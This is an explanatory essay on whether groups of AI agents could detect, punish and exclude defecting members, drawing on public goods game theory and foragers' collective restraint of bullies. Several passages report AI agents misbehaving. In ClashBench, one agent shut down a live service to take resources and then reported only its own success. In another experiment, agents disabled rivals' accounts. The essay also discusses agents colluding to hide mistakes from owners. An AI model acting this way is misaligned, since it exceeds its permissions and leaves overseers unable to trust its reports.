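# Could Populations of AI Agents Police and Exclude Defecting Members?

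## What does it mean for AI agents to police one another?

AI agents police one another when they detect a member that breaks a shared rule and penalise it, excluding it from the group if necessary, without waiting for a human supervisor or central controller. The idea has drawn interest because agents from different companies increasingly meet in the same digital spaces and act faster than people can follow. Some writers hope that many agents could restrain a dangerous one, much as small egalitarian human groups restrained bullies. That hope assumes both that agents can enforce rules on each other and that they would enforce rules people want.

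### Terms and a running example

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes communicating with other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes how agents are usually built. Software runs a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the model's next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, requires as a practical minimum that an agent can reliably make three tool calls on its own from a general description of the task.

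A population here is a group of several agents whose actions affect what the others do or know. Its members may be different products from different companies, or many copies of one product, each with its own working memory. Copies behave more alike than people do. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the security-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, mentions a trial in which 18 of 30 agents running the same model independently chose the same name for their piece of a shared software project. In a population of near-copies, the watchers may therefore have the same blind spots as the agents they watch.

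As a running example, take four companies that each have 20 hours of spare processor time a day. Each company's agent decides how many of those hours to put into a common pool. Suppose each pooled hour does the work of 1.6 ordinary hours, because one company's jobs fill another's idle time. The rule is that each agent puts in all its spare hours and takes out a quarter of the output.

Arrangements like this are still mostly in the future. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. But smaller versions of the same problem already exist. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents with a fixed daily allowance of calls to an outside software service. Each agent calls the service whenever that helps its task, the allowance runs out early, and work stalls even for agents that made few calls. In one Anthropic experiment,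 agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate, and they flooded the system with requests. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which gave four agents a shared reserve of renewable electricity, notes that the same problem can arise with computing capacity.

A defector is a member that breaks a rule or agreement for its own gain at the others' expense. A free-rider is a defector that takes a share of a common benefit without contributing to it, such as an agent that keeps its 20 hours and still collects a quarter of the pool's output. An agent that contributes in full but takes a double share also defects. Neither term implies malice, since the agent may be pursuing the task its owner set.

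In peer punishment, members themselves penalize another member, usually losing something by doing so. Exclusion means cutting a member off from interaction, resources or membership; in human groups, this is usually called ostracism. A member's reputation is what others know or believe about its past conduct, and a reputation system records that conduct so that others can decide whom to deal with.

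Current AI agents sometimes take resources that others are using. In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource already held by another running job. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task while the other job failed. One agent, asked to start training a model, shut down a live service to free memory on a graphics chip and reported only that training was under way. These agents worked on a single machine with broad permissions and had made no agreement with anyone, so the figure measures readiness to take resources more than defection.

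### The public goods game

Economists study this kind of conflict with the public goods game. Each of N players starts with e tokens and puts some number of them, c, into a common project. The organiser multiplies the total by a factor α and splits the result equally among all players, whatever each of them put in. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, who had AI agents play the game, write a player's payoff as:

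payoff = (e − c) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

The first term is what the player kept, and the second is an equal share of the project. The dilemma arises when α is above 1 but below N, because each contributed token then increases the group's total wealth but returns less than one token to the contributor.

Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, used four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, the same figures as in the computing pool. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, these are the possible results:

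| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Each token a player contributes returns 0.4 of a token to that player (1.6 divided by 4). Keeping all 20 tokens therefore leaves a player 12 tokens better off than contributing them, whatever the others do. The player ends with 44 instead of 32 if the other three contribute everything, and with 20 instead of 8 if they contribute nothing. A lone free-rider also leaves each of the other three with 8 fewer tokens. If all four follow this reasoning and keep their tokens, each ends with 20 instead of the 32 they would have had if everyone had contributed.

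Punishment can make free-riding less profitable than contributing. In Pfattheicher and Keller's version, players see what the others contributed and can then spend their own tokens to punish a player they choose, who loses three tokens for each one spent. Suppose one agent keeps all its tokens, and each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens to punish it. The free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. The punishers end with 22 each.

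If one of the three contributors saves its 2 tokens, it ends with 24 while the two punishers have 22. The free-rider then loses only 12 and ends with 32, the same as it would have earned by contributing, so the penalty no longer deters it. The contributor that saved its tokens is a second-order free-rider, meaning that it obeys the rule but leaves others to spend resources punishing defectors. Deterrence is itself a common good, because every member benefits from it whether or not it helped punish.

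People who don't contribute to a group may still punish others who don't. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first identified people who would contribute nothing however much others gave, and people who would match what others gave. Both types then played a single round with punishment available. Among those who met someone who had contributed less than they had, 57% of the free riders punished, compared with 44% of the matchers, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. Anger was associated with punishing in both groups. AI agents may have no similar impulse, so a designer cannot assume that some will punish at a loss just because some people do.

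### Four steps of enforcement

Players in the game get an accurate report of who contributed, and every penalty takes effect. Real groups have to work for both. To enforce a rule outside the laboratory, members must notice what someone did, agree that it was an offence, act together, and make the penalty hold.

Noticing a defection depends largely on records. Somebody in the computing pool has to discover that an agent declared 5 spare hours when it had 20. This is difficult between companies, because each keeps its own logs and, as Reid and colleagues point out, those logs can't be linked unless the companies build a way to do it. The offender's own account is a poor substitute. In ClashBench, 31.9% of the runs in which an agent succeeded at another job's expense ended with a message that mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

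Agents may all see the same act and still disagree about whether it is an offence. An agent that held back its spare hours, for example, may have been saving them for a client's emergency, or may have taken "spare" to mean whatever remained after a safety margin. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) puts this problem at the centre of its theory of how a community without police can have law. In its model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, and each buyer has a private sense of what counts as a broken contract, which the other buyer cannot reconstruct. The buyers need a "common logic", a public way of classifying acts as wrongful or not wrongful that gives everyone the same answer. Village elders or a merchants' guild can supply one without having any power to punish.

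The same model shows why members must act together. Suppose the seller charges 10 for a good that costs 6 to deliver, and values next period's profit as much as today's. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 6. If only that buyer stays away in the next period, the seller loses a profit of 4, which is less than it saved. If both buyers stay away, it loses 8, which is more than it saved.

The buyer who was not cheated still has to give up a purchase to join the boycott, which invites second-order free-riding, or leaving the punishment to others. Hadfield and Weingast respond that a member who joins the boycott shows the others that the arrangement is still worth keeping, while a single refusal leads them to conclude that it has collapsed. This gives each member a strong reason to take part, but it also makes the system brittle, because the boycott in their model needs every member.

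A penalty works only if the offender cannot escape it. Reid and colleagues note that reputation depends on lasting identity, because an agent with a bad record can otherwise return under a new name. Anthropic adds that people can copy or repurpose an agent at will, and that agents enter the market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. The penalty must also fall on someone who can change the behaviour. Barring one agent from the computing pool achieves little if the company that owns it starts another right away, so the members would do better to bar the company.

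Policing requires a common rule as well as the ability to shut others out. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program in three different languages, and at first none knew about the others. Some ended the contest by disabling their rivals' accounts. These lockouts excluded rivals, but they weren't policing, because the agents had no common rule to break.

### Peers, authorities and outsiders

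Either the members or an authority can carry out these steps. Hadfield and Weingast call enforcement decentralised when ordinary members each decide whether to penalise an offender, without officials such as police or judges deciding for them. In the computing pool, the three other agents might refuse to run the offender's jobs. Under central enforcement, the pool's operator would set a quota and its software would cut off any agent that exceeded it. The two can also be combined, for instance when a neutral body rules on offences and leaves the boycott to the members.

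The two arrangements differ in what members pay and when. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) explain in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* that peer punishers pay for each offender they punish, and pay nothing when nobody offends. In what they call "pool punishment", members fund an enforcer in advance, as taxpayers fund a police force, and the cost is the same even when nobody offends.

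When a group talks about "penalties", it may not make clear who would impose them. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), AI agents deliberated about rules for their own group, and their proposals often contained words such as "penalty" and "punishment". But in all 30 runs, the agents left the penalties to an overseer or to the simulation software, and none proposed that members pay to punish each other.

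The need for peer enforcement depends on who else could intervene. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Where one organisation owns every agent, it can reconfigure or switch off the offender. Where several organisations share an agreement, they can build quotas and common records into the system their agents use. On the open internet, no authority can order a shutdown of everyone's agents. Peer enforcement could help most there, but the lasting identities and shared definitions it relies on are also scarcest there.

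A group can complete all four steps and still enforce a bad rule. Theorists had argued that punishment can sustain any norm, cooperative or not. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested this experimentally with a game in which contributing was wasteful, and found that peer punishment helped enforce a norm of contributing anyway.

A rule can also benefit the group but harm outsiders. The four agents might agree never to sell surplus computing time below a fixed price, and to expel any member that does. In the game's terms, an agent that offered customers a lower price would then be the defector. The agents might also agree never to report one another's mistakes to their owners. That would be collusion, meaning cooperation among agents, open or tacit, against the interests of those they are meant to serve. Stronger peer enforcement would make either agreement more likely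 to last.

Small egalitarian human groups attract attention in this debate because they had no ruler, so ordinary members had to notice, judge and punish offences themselves. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. Most modern societies leave serious enforcement to a state, so they are a poor model for a population with no authority above it. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) points to examples beyond egalitarian groups in Elinor Ostrom's work on communities that kept shared resources from overuse without a government to enforce the limits.

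## How did egalitarian human groups restrain aggressive members?

Small foraging bands restrained aggressive members mainly by acting together. They began with mockery and criticism, and when these failed, some went on to ostracism, desertion or killing. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) gives a detailed account, centred on a puzzle posed by the anthropologist Bruce Knauft. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas live in dominance hierarchies, and so have most human societies of the past five thousand years, yet nomadic foragers have no chiefs who can give orders. If humans had lost an inborn tendency towards hierarchy, they must have regained it very quickly.

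Boehm argues that some members of an egalitarian band still want to dominate the rest, but the rest combine to dominate them instead. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy because it inverts the usual pyramid of power, putting the would-be rulers at the bottom. The resulting equality is political and holds mostly among adult men. Nobody may command another household, but a husband may still dominate his wife.

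### What Boehm surveyed

In a 1993 article, which P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* excerpts, Boehm proposed that members of egalitarian societies produce this equality on purpose. Many anthropologists had attributed it to circumstances. For example, people who carry everything they own cannot accumulate wealth, and people who keep changing camps are hard to command. Boehm objected that egalitarian societies also include settled farmers and herders, and that no single circumstance accounts for them all. These societies share small local groups and a belief that nobody should boss the others.

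The evidence came from a library survey that Boehm began in the early 1980s. He looked for reports of followers restraining a leader or a bully, and also for small societies ruled by one person, since these would have counted against the idea. The survey eventually covered perhaps half of the ethnography available in English or French. Usable descriptions were too rare for a random sample, and scores of books on foragers yielded only a few dozen reports.

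Ethnographers usually stayed for a year or two and studied something other than politics, so they could easily miss a crisis that came once in a generation. Colonial governments also discouraged executions, or at least talk of them. Boehm thinks many accounts of killings came from stories that bands told about their past, not from events that ethnographers witnessed. A survey like this can establish that a practice existed on several continents, but not how often bands used it or how often it failed.

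### From ridicule to desertion

Boehm ranks the sanctions by severity. Criticism, ridicule and disobedience are the mildest. Ostracism, expulsion, desertion and removal from leadership are stronger, and killing is the last resort. Gossip comes before any of these. Members of a band use it to keep track of one another's conduct, and because everybody knows this, gossip itself deters misconduct.

Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari Desert, gives the most detailed description of ridicule. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal does not announce it. He sits quietly until somebody asks what he saw, then says that he is no good at hunting and saw perhaps one tiny thing. The people who go to carry the meat home complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones. A healer told Lee that they belittle the meat to "cool his heart and make him gentle,"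 because a young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants, and one day his pride will make him kill somebody.

This ridicule falls on hunters who have broken no rule, so it is more prevention than punishment. The !Kung also prevent trouble without insulting anyone, by giving credit for a kill, and the job of sharing out the meat, to whoever owns the first arrow that struck the animal. Men often trade arrows, so the owner may not have been on the hunt. The best hunters therefore don't regularly get to share out the meat from their own kills.

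Leaders elsewhere, who had no police to enforce their orders, met similar resistance. When a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they let him know that he amused them. Some Paliyan men in India invoked the gods while trying to take charge in a crisis, and their followers mocked both the men and the gods. A hunting party among the Bihor, also in India, ignored the lead of an influential shaman who knew little about hunting.

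Some groups go further and ostracize the offender. The G/wi of the Kalahari pretend not to hear an offender, or deliberately misunderstand him, until he reforms or joins another band. The Utku, an Inuit band of fewer than three dozen people in northern Canada, treated the anthropologist Jean Briggs more gently. A family had adopted her, but the band came to find her too assertive and kept her at the edge of its social life for three months. It let her stay and was willing to readmit her fully if her behaviour changed. Boehm thinks ostracism hurts because it is unanimous. Someone whose social world is only a few dozen people has nobody else to turn to.

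A band that could not safely expel a dangerous man could leave him behind. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent, and Geronimo's Apache followers deserted him when his campaigns became nearly suicidal. Other groups let such a man stay but removed him as leader. Among the Assiniboin of North America, a chief could lose his position for conspicuous meanness.

### Killing

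Mild sanctions stop working on someone everybody fears. The first person to criticise a repeat killer, or a shaman believed to kill by magic, may become the next victim. Boehm distinguishes the killing of such people from more ordinary homicides over jealousy or revenge, after which the killer usually moves to another band. In a collective killing, the group decides together and often asks a relative of the target to carry it out, so that the target's family does not take revenge on another family.

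Lee recorded the killing of /Twi, a !Kung man who had killed three people. The community ambushed him in full daylight and fatally wounded him. As he lay dying, all the men shot poisoned arrows into him until, in one informant's words, "he looked like a porcupine." After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Because everybody had taken part, an avenger could not single out one killer.

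Other cases are harder to classify. When two !Kung men fought over a woman, their relatives joined in, and a man named Gau killed Hxome, the father of one of the rivals, with a poisoned arrow. An ally of Hxome's son later walked into Gau's camp and shot him three times. Gau's own people did nothing until the attacker raised a spear to stab him as well. Gau had a history of killing, and Boehm suggests that his group may have been glad to be rid of him, which would make this something like an execution. But the killer said he did it because Gau owned a waterhole, as Hxome had, so his death would leave a dead waterhole owner on each side. The camp's failure to defend Gau is consistent with both explanations.

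At least one bully seems to have gone unpunished. Early Scandinavian explorers described a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly, and whose band treated him with great "respect". Nobody had acted against him by the time the observations ended. Boehm guesses that somebody eventually did, or that Greenland was exceptional, but he has no evidence for either.

A later count gives some idea of what provoked collective killings. Boehm (2014), in *The moral consequences of social selection*, reprints a table from his 2012 book *Moral Origins*. It covers 50 foraging societies of a kind he thinks predominated in the late Pleistocene, the last part of the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. In 24 of them, ethnographers reported at least one such killing. The reports divide as follows:

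| Reported offence | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidating the group by malicious sorcery | 11 |
| Repeated murder | 5 |
| Acting as a tyrant in some other way | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |
| Sexual offences | 6 |
| Breaking a taboo and so endangering the group | 5 |
| Theft, or cheating over shared meat | 2 |
| Betraying the group to outsiders | 2 |
| An unnamed "serious" or "shocking" act | 2 |
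| Not specified | 7 |
| **Total** | **45** |

Intimidation accounts for 21 of the 45 reports, while theft and cheating together account for two. Boehm looked more closely at ten of the societies and found that all of them punished theft in some way, but only about half punished lying or cheating. People mostly dealt with cheats by avoiding them. An AI agent that withholds its spare computing hours is more like someone who cheats when sharing meat than like a murderer, so the ethnography offers a better precedent for refusing to deal with such an agent than for destroying it.

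The sorcery reports need careful interpretation. Some shamans did exploit the fear of magic. One Netsilik Inuit shaman, asked to stop a snowstorm, announced that his guardian spirit needed to have sex with two girls. But a group can also kill someone for a death that person did not cause. In central Canada, people believed an old woman had used sorcery against a man who had rejected her, and when he died they killed her and her sons. Boehm had earlier hesitated to count the killing of witches as resistance to domination. Without the sorcery cases, the table has ten reports of killing for intimidation.

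### What punishment cost the punishers

Players in public goods experiments pay to punish free-riders, but Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, argued in 2012 that people outside the laboratory seldom punish alone at a loss to themselves. He found little field evidence that such punishment sustains cooperation. Small societies without a state rely more on gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which demand little of the people who use them, and on group-organised violence. On this view, the experiments provide some evidence about people's motives but don't explain how real groups keep order.

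Most of Boehm's material supports Guala here. If twenty people laugh at a boaster, each risks almost nothing. Boehm says that people who punish as a group lose very little, while the offender may lose everything.

The exceptions matter, though, because they involve the most dangerous offenders. People in foraging bands have died trying to stop fights, and one impromptu !Kung execution of a feared killer went so badly that there were other casualties. Before a group can act together at little risk to each member, somebody has to suggest it, and that person bears most of the risk, which the others can decline to share. On Guala's argument, second-order free-riding is therefore a smaller problem, but it doesn't disappear.

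### What made collective restraint possible

Language helps a group restrain an aggressor because its members can sound one another out in private. Through gossip, they can also describe events the listener did not see, so the whole group can connect separate incidents to one person. Chimpanzees are poor at sharing such information, as an episode at Gombe in Tanzania illustrates. A female named Passion and her adult daughter Pom hunted the infants of mothers who were foraging alone, and ate perhaps close to a dozen. Some of the mothers later tried to enlist males, but the males behaved as though they had no idea what had happened. Boehm points out that everyone in a human band would soon have known who was attacking isolated members and how.

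Weapons made it easier for weak people to kill strong ones. Chimpanzees fight with their teeth and muscles, and use sticks and stones mostly to bluff. A weak man with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a strong man from a distance or in his sleep, and the anthropologist James Woodburn observed that Hadza men could do this at little risk. Strong men have weapons too, but when one blow can kill, winning depends less on a fighter's size and more on how many people are on his side.

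Members also depended on the group for food. Among the Aché of Paraguay, people got on average three quarters of their food from others outside their nuclear family. In the Arctic, a person living alone would almost certainly die. A hunter usually needed his band more than it needed him. Leaders in such societies controlled no food supply of their own and had nobody to enforce their orders.

Exclusion was incomplete, however, because a man who had killed could usually find another band to take him in, and some Inuit outcasts formed their own colonies. In one such colony, a man took another man's wife and taunted him, then took a second man's wife. One of the husbands and another man then killed him. People in a small cluster of neighbouring bands can sometimes avoid the consequences of a bad reputation, even though they can seldom escape the reputation itself.

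Members also agreed on what counted as an offence. They praised generosity and modesty and condemned boasting, stinginess and giving orders. Boehm calls this an egalitarian ethos. These shared values gave the band what Hadfield and Weingast call a "common logic" for judging offences.

Circumstances also helped restrain aggressive members, though they were not the only restraint. Ronay (2025), in *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, argues that the Hadza have little to gain from dominance, because they share food and cannot carry much property. The Yanomamö of Brazil and Venezuela get animal protein from game that gathers at particular river bends, so a man strong enough to hold such a place gains from aggression. Boehm found that nomadic foragers were egalitarian everywhere, while some foragers who settled in villages and stored food developed classes and powerful leaders. Yet the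 Tolowa and the Coastal Yurok of North America also settled and stored food, and they kept their leaders weak. Trigger, in *All People Are [Not] Good*, concludes from early civilisations that gossip and ridicule eventually fail as societies grow.

### Do recent foragers resemble ancient ones?

All of this evidence comes from people whom ethnographers met in roughly the past two centuries. Boehm extends it to prehistory by what he calls ethnographic analogy. As the blog Darwinian Conservatism (2024) explains it, if foragers kill bullies in all six world regions where they have lived, then foragers have probably done so since the late Pleistocene. Boehm adds that his ethnographies cover only about a century, and predicts that ten thousand years of records would show such a killing in every mobile foraging society. No such records exist, and the 26 societies with no reported killing cannot confirm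 his prediction.

*The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticises a tradition of anthropology, including Boehm's work, for treating equality as a uniform result of living by foraging. Scholars in that tradition generally assumed that what is common among modern foragers must have been innate in our earliest ancestors. The point about innateness describes Boehm poorly, because he thinks people are inclined to dominate and must work to stay equal, but he does infer how early humans lived from how modern foragers live.

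*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger version of this argument from Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki. Farmers and states have pushed many recent foragers onto marginal land, where there is little to store or fight over, and these foragers also trade and mix with their neighbours. Foragers who had the rich coasts and river valleys to themselves may have lived quite differently. Under their "diverse histories" model, Singh and Glowacki argue that anthropologists have underestimated how many groups were settled, unequal and able to cooperate on a large scale long before farming.

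Thomson and colleagues searched a large ethnographic database for passages on status and social ranking among 73 foraging cultures. The first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality, though they caution that their search terms may have skewed the result. They then coded 666 observations from four African groups that probably had no recent common ancestry. In three of the groups, members formed coalitions to suppress domineering behaviour. The fourth, whose economy relied more on work with delayed benefits, used fewer means of keeping people equal.

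These results support a modest version of Boehm's claim. Several unrelated peoples have restrained bullies collectively, so human groups can do it without a state. That remains true even if many Pleistocene societies had chiefs. A claim about human evolution would also require evidence that the practice was common and lasted long enough to change human nature.

### The execution hypothesis

Wrangham (2021), in *The Execution Hypothesis for the Evolution of a Morality of Fairness*, argues that over thousands of generations, groups killed their most violent men often enough to make the species less aggressive. The hypothesis depends on a distinction between two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is impulsive, like hitting someone who has just insulted you. Proactive aggression is premeditated, like waiting until he falls asleep to attack him. Partly separate neural pathways control the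 two in animals, and apparently in humans as well, so evolution could reduce one without reducing the other.

Wrangham takes *Homo heidelbergensis*, which lived half a million years ago, to be the immediate ancestor of our species. He supposes that it lived in groups of perhaps 20 to 30, each dominated by an alpha male who had beaten every challenger one at a time and kept his position by reacting fast and violently to any threat. He infers this from living apes and from fossils in which males are larger than females.

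Wrangham argues that between 400,000 and 300,000 years ago, language became good enough for subordinate males to plot. A chimpanzee that attacks the alpha cannot be sure that its allies will follow, but males who can agree on a time and place can kill him at little risk to themselves. Chimpanzee coalitions do occasionally kill or drive out a high-ranking male, as Boehm notes, but another alpha usually takes over. In Wrangham's account, human conspirators could kill the next alpha in the same way, so the position disappeared. Power passed to an alliance of men, who could then impose rules on everyone else.

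A man who is killed young has no more children and cannot support those he already has. If a hot temper is partly heritable, and hot-tempered men are killed more often than others, each generation will contain slightly fewer of them. Wrangham estimates that this process has run for about 12,000 generations.

Fossils provide a rough test. Animals bred for tameness tend to acquire other traits as well, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Wrangham lists several such traits that separate *Homo sapiens* from its ancestor, including a smaller body and brain, a shorter and narrower face, smaller molars and less difference between the sexes. He calls the change self-domestication because no other species did the breeding. The smaller face and molars first appear in fossils about 315,000 years old from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, and the other traits appear at various later dates.

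The genetic evidence is preliminary. Modern humans have changes in domestication-related genes that Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human relatives, lack. According to one analysis, these changes began between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, as the hypothesis predicts.

Even if all this evidence holds up, it indicates that people became less reactive but doesn't identify killing as the cause. Neither Boehm's table nor Wrangham's argument includes the share of men killed this way in each generation, and without that figure nobody can calculate whether selection was strong enough to cause the change. The dates are also uncertain. Boehm cites an estimate that fully modern language is only about 100,000 years old, some 200,000 years too late for the plots Wrangham describes. Both writers therefore rely on simpler forms of speech that left no trace.

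If Wrangham's hypothesis is right, the foragers whom ethnographers met had inherited milder tempers because earlier groups had executed men who lashed out. Their success at restraining aggressive members would then depend partly on a history that AI agents do not share, which makes foragers a weaker model for those agents. The executions would still have left people dangerous, since they favored men who could plan a killing together.

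### Rival explanations of reduced aggression

Perhaps women preferred gentler men. Wrangham replies that preference alone does not stop a determined bully, who can coerce women and attack his rivals. This reply holds only if women and their families could not refuse the bully. If they could, he would have left fewer children even if nobody used force against him.

Reputation might have had a similar effect. Boehm describes the biologist Richard Alexander's idea that people choose generous partners for marriage and cooperation, so generous people prosper. Injured Aché, for example, get more help if they have been generous in the past. Boehm thinks this works alongside punishment. He also notes that ostracism and shaming harm an offender's prospects less than death does, but happen much more often. Together, they could produce as much selection as a few executions. Wrangham counters that capital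 punishment is the only mechanism known to work systematically against violent domineering men in small societies. That is hard to reconcile with Boehm's survey, in which some bands expelled such men or walked away from them.

Alexander also gave warfare a major role, arguing that groups whose members cooperated well would have beaten groups whose members fought among themselves. Wrangham accepts that war mattered but raises three objections. Chimpanzees die in fights between groups at about the same rate as hunter-gatherers, so war does not set humans apart. Someone who hangs back in battle benefits from the sacrifices of others and should leave more descendants than those who fight. The theory also does not explain why or when violence within the group would decline. This last objection seems the strongest, since a fierce temper could help in war. Wrangham nevertheless regards the two accounts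 as largely compatible, and the evidence does not rule out several causes working together.

### Which conditions are observed and which are inferred

Ethnographers have documented each of the enabling conditions among recent foragers. For the distant past the evidence is uneven:

| Condition | Observed in recent foragers | Basis for the distant past |
|---|---|---|
| Language for planning and reporting | Private talk that leads to group decisions | Inferred; speech leaves no fossils |
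| Weapons that let the weak kill the strong | Spears and poisoned arrows, used in !Kung killings | Wooden javelins from about 400,000 years ago; their use against bullies is inferred |
| Shared knowledge of conduct | Constant gossip about who is stingy, violent or proud | Inferred from language |
| Dependence on the group for food | Wide sharing of meat; near-certain death alone in the Arctic | Regular hunting of medium-sized game from about 250,000 years ago; sharing is inferred |
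| Agreement on what counts as an offence | Stated values, such as the !Kung healer's | Inferred from recent foragers |

Ethnographers found these conditions together, so they could not tell which were necessary. But the Tolowa and the Coastal Yurok show that a group could settle down, store food and still keep its leaders weak. Boehm's survey includes no comparable case of a band that restrained its bullies without weapons or without gossip.

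## When is punishing a defector worth the cost?

Punishing a defector is worthwhile when the punisher gains more from the restored cooperation than they lose by punishing. This depends on the size of the group, how many members share the work of punishing, how long they will stay together, and whether the defector can retaliate. Foraging bands kept the burden small by acting together, but someone still had to go first. Theorists have asked when selfish members would take on that burden, and experimenters have found that people often punish when theory predicts they would not.

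### Why punishment is a public good

In the four-player public goods game, with 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6, if a lone free-rider reforms, each of the other three players gains 8 tokens a round. One of them could bring this about alone by spending 5 tokens on punishment, which would cost the free-rider more than it gained by free-riding. If the free-rider does reform, the punisher pays once and gains 8 tokens in every later round. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues that much of the experimental evidence for punishment comes from situations like this, where punishers may expect a net gain.

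Each contributor would still do better if someone else paid the 5 tokens, so punishment is a public good like the project it protects. In a large group, a lone punisher also waits much longer to recover the cost. If 18 players share a project that doubles whatever they put in, each member gets only a ninth of what a reformed free-rider contributes.

Groups sometimes settle who will punish a defector without discussing it. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) ran an experiment in which some group members were better able to punish than others. The groups tacitly left punishment to the strongest member, even when punishing made that member worse off. If all members are equally able to punish, there is no such obvious candidate.

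*Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* lists other solutions that theorists have proposed, including reputation, exclusion and the punishment of members who fail to punish. Punishing non-punishers raises the same problem again, because whoever does it also takes a loss.

### Punishing only when enough others will join

Most earlier models assumed that a punisher attacks every defector, whatever the other members do. Such a punisher fares badly when it is rare, because it bears the whole burden of punishing a group of defectors. Natural selection would remove punishers before they became common enough to share that burden. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) avoid this problem by letting punishers find out how many others are willing to punish before they act.

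In their model, strangers form a group and meet for a number of rounds. Punishers first signal, at a loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish. All members then choose whether to cooperate, and the punishers may jointly punish those who did not. A punisher takes part only if at least τ other members have signalled, so punishment requires at least τ + 1 signallers. If there are fewer, the punishers do not punish, and they defect like everyone else.

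| Symbol | Meaning | Benchmark value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Members in the group | 18 |
| T | Expected number of rounds | 25 |
| c | Cost of cooperating | 1 |
| b | Total benefit of one member's cooperation, shared equally | 2 |
| q | Cost of signalling | 1.5 |
| p | Loss to a member who suffers punishment | 1.5 |
| k | Cost of punishing one defector alone | 1.5 |
| a | How steeply the cost falls as punishers join | 2 |
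| e | Chance that a member defects despite the threat | 0.1 |

The table measures costs and benefits in units of c. When n<sub>p</sub> members punish a defector together, each of them pays:

cost per punisher = k / n<sub>p</sub><sup>a</sup>

With a = 2, a lone punisher loses 1.5 for each defector punished. Two punishers lose 0.375 each, or 0.75 in total, so the total loss falls as well as each punisher's share. Boyd and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone.

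Suppose exactly three members are willing to punish and each knows that two others are needed. In the first round, the 15 other members all defect and the three must punish every one of them. Counting the signal, the punishing and its own contribution, each punisher has a net loss of 4.8 that round. The others then cooperate to avoid more punishment, apart from occasional lapses. In each later round, a punisher gains 0.9 from cooperation, loses 0.15 on average for its own lapses, and loses 0.28 by punishing other members' lapses, for a net gain of 0.47. Over 24 such rounds it gains 11.2, which more than makes up for the first-round loss.

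The same calculation for other numbers of punishers gives:

| Willing punishers | Cost to each per defector | Opening round | Each later round | Total over 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | −27.8 | −1.65 | −67.4 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −8.4 | +0.11 | −5.7 |
| 3 | 0.17 | −4.8 | +0.47 | +6.4 |
| 4 | 0.09 | −3.5 | +0.59 | +10.7 |
| 5 | 0.06 | −2.9 | +0.65 | +12.7 |

Punishing becomes worthwhile at three. Each row assumes that every willing member is needed. If one stayed out, nobody would punish or cooperate, and everyone would earn nothing.

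Punishment must meet a stricter condition to evolve, because groups form at random. A punisher often lands in a group with too few others and wastes its signal. It may also land in a group with more than enough, where the others could have punished without it. The gains in groups with exactly the right number have to outweigh both kinds of loss. Using the benchmark values, Boyd and colleagues found that punishers can persist only if they are already fairly common and punishment requires at least four of them to act together.

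Rare punishers can spread only if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. In the model, a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups, has this effect. Even then, rare punishers do not spread if cooperation returns twice its cost, but they do if it returns four times its cost and no more than four members have to act. A designer could build a willingness to punish into a group of AI agents, so how punishers spread when rare matters less for them than whether punishing is worth the cost once enough members are willing.

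In the model, second-order free-riders, who leave punishment to others, cooperate as soon as they face a credible threat. They therefore do better than members who cooperate only after being punished, and replace them. They cannot also replace the punishers, because groups with too few punishers lose the benefits of cooperation. The population settles into a mixture of punishers and free-riders. If punishment requires at least four of a group's 18 members, the group still gets about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

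Signaling a willingness to punish has to lower the sender's payoff, because an agent might otherwise signal and then leave the punishing to others. In the model, this loss, q, is large enough that agents don't gain by bluffing. Without it, a group could count enough volunteers and then discover that few of them were willing to punish.

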